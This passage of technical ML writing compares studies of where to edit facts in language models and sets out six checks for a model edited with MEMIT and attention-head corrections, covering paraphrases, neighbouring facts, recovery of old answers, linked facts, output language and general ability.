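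Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, reached a compatible conclusion by trying every layer for every fact. On CounterFact, editing every fact at the one layer that worked best overall succeeded 98.71% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B and 100% in Gemma3-12B. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact gave 100% in all three models, so locating facts one by one could add almost nothing. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, at 6 to 8 points in two of the models.

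The best single layer differs between models, and localisation can help to find it. Datta and colleagues score each layer *l* by

score(l) = Σ ⟨∇ₗ loss(old answer), ∇ₗ loss(new answer)⟩

where the sum runs over a sample of facts and ∇ₗ is the gradient with respect to that layer's weights. A high score means that the two answers depend on the layer's weights in similar ways. Across several datasets and editors in GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way gave overall scores about 2% higher than layers chosen by causal tracing. On one dataset, they beat random layers by an average of 8.69% across the three models. Causal tracing also did better than random choice, so averages over many facts do carry some information about where to edit.

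Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that an edit's immediate success is the wrong measure. They fine-tuned only selected components in three models to change the sport each model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They compared selecting components by their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, with selecting the MLPs that add information about a subject to the residual stream. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, editing these MLPs produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than editing the other components did.

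They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the subject MLPs. Retraining provided evidence only for this task, because the old answers were either too easy or too hard to recover on the other tasks.

These findings are compatible, because tracing a single fact does not predict whether an edit will work immediately, but where the edit is made can affect how well it lasts. Guo and colleagues found that methods that choose components by their effect on the output tend to select those that extract an answer, and that editing these components leaves the old fact readable in early layers. This is a bad sign for editing attention heads, because MEMAT's corrections also act on extraction. Even a ranking that identified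 the best heads for raising the new object's probability may not make the edit more durable.

Wang and Veitch give another reason a ranking can look better than it is. Inference-Time Intervention uses the same recorded outputs to choose which heads to change and to compute what to add to them. A head with a poor probe therefore also gets a noisy vector, so a failed edit does not show that the head is a bad target.

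### Six checks for a corrected model

Each check should compare the original model, the model after MEMIT, and the model after head corrections. If a failure appears after MEMIT, the insertion step should be examined. If it appears only after the corrections, the problem is in the ranking or training. Each test language should be scored separately, since an average could hide failures in Catalan if the model does well in English.

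1. Paraphrases: ask for the edited fact in wordings that neither step used. The edit fails if the new object wins only on the original wording. If this happens after MEMIT, use more wordings in the search for each fact's target value. If the corrections cause it, train them on more wordings. If only Catalan fails, find the cause with the diagnosis for failed edits before changing any heads.

2. Neighbouring facts: ask about similar subjects that nobody edited. A typical failure puts the Louvre in Rome too. If it appears after MEMIT, increase λ, the weight on old associations. If it appears after the corrections, strengthen their size penalty or extend the drift term to unedited subjects.

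3. Recovery of the old answer: begin the Catalan prompt with *París* repeated several times, then do the same with *Londres* as a control. The edit fails if the first prefix produces *París* clearly more often than the second produces *Londres*. Add a prompt that challenges the new answer without naming the old one. If the old answer returns after MEMIT, revisit the insertion. If the corrections make recovery more common, check whether the selected heads carry old objects, and choose others if they do.

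4. Linked facts: use questions whose original versions the unedited model answers correctly in the same language. Score them separately by whether the edited fact comes first or second. An answer that follows from Paris instead of Rome is a failure. If the edited fact comes second, edit deeper MLPs with two-step prompts, as IFMET does. If it comes first and the paraphrases succeeded, look at how later layers use the edit, which head corrections may improve.

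5. Output language: let the model write its own answer instead of comparing two given words. It fails if it answers a Catalan question with "Rome" or an English one with *Roma*. In the first case, look for heads that signal the output language and train the corrections on Catalan prompts. In the second, the corrections may push every answer towards Catalan, so make them smaller or switch them on only for Catalan questions. Use only objects whose names differ between the languages.

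6. General ability: measure perplexity on ordinary text, accuracy on exam questions and the quality of open-ended answers. Include questions where a passage contradicts what the model knows, and repeat the tests as the number of edits grows. If ability falls after MEMIT, insert fewer facts or use an editor that protects the original weights better. If it falls only after the corrections, reduce their size or apply them only at the last token. A severe loss of ability can also cause failures in the other five checks, so repair it before acting on them.
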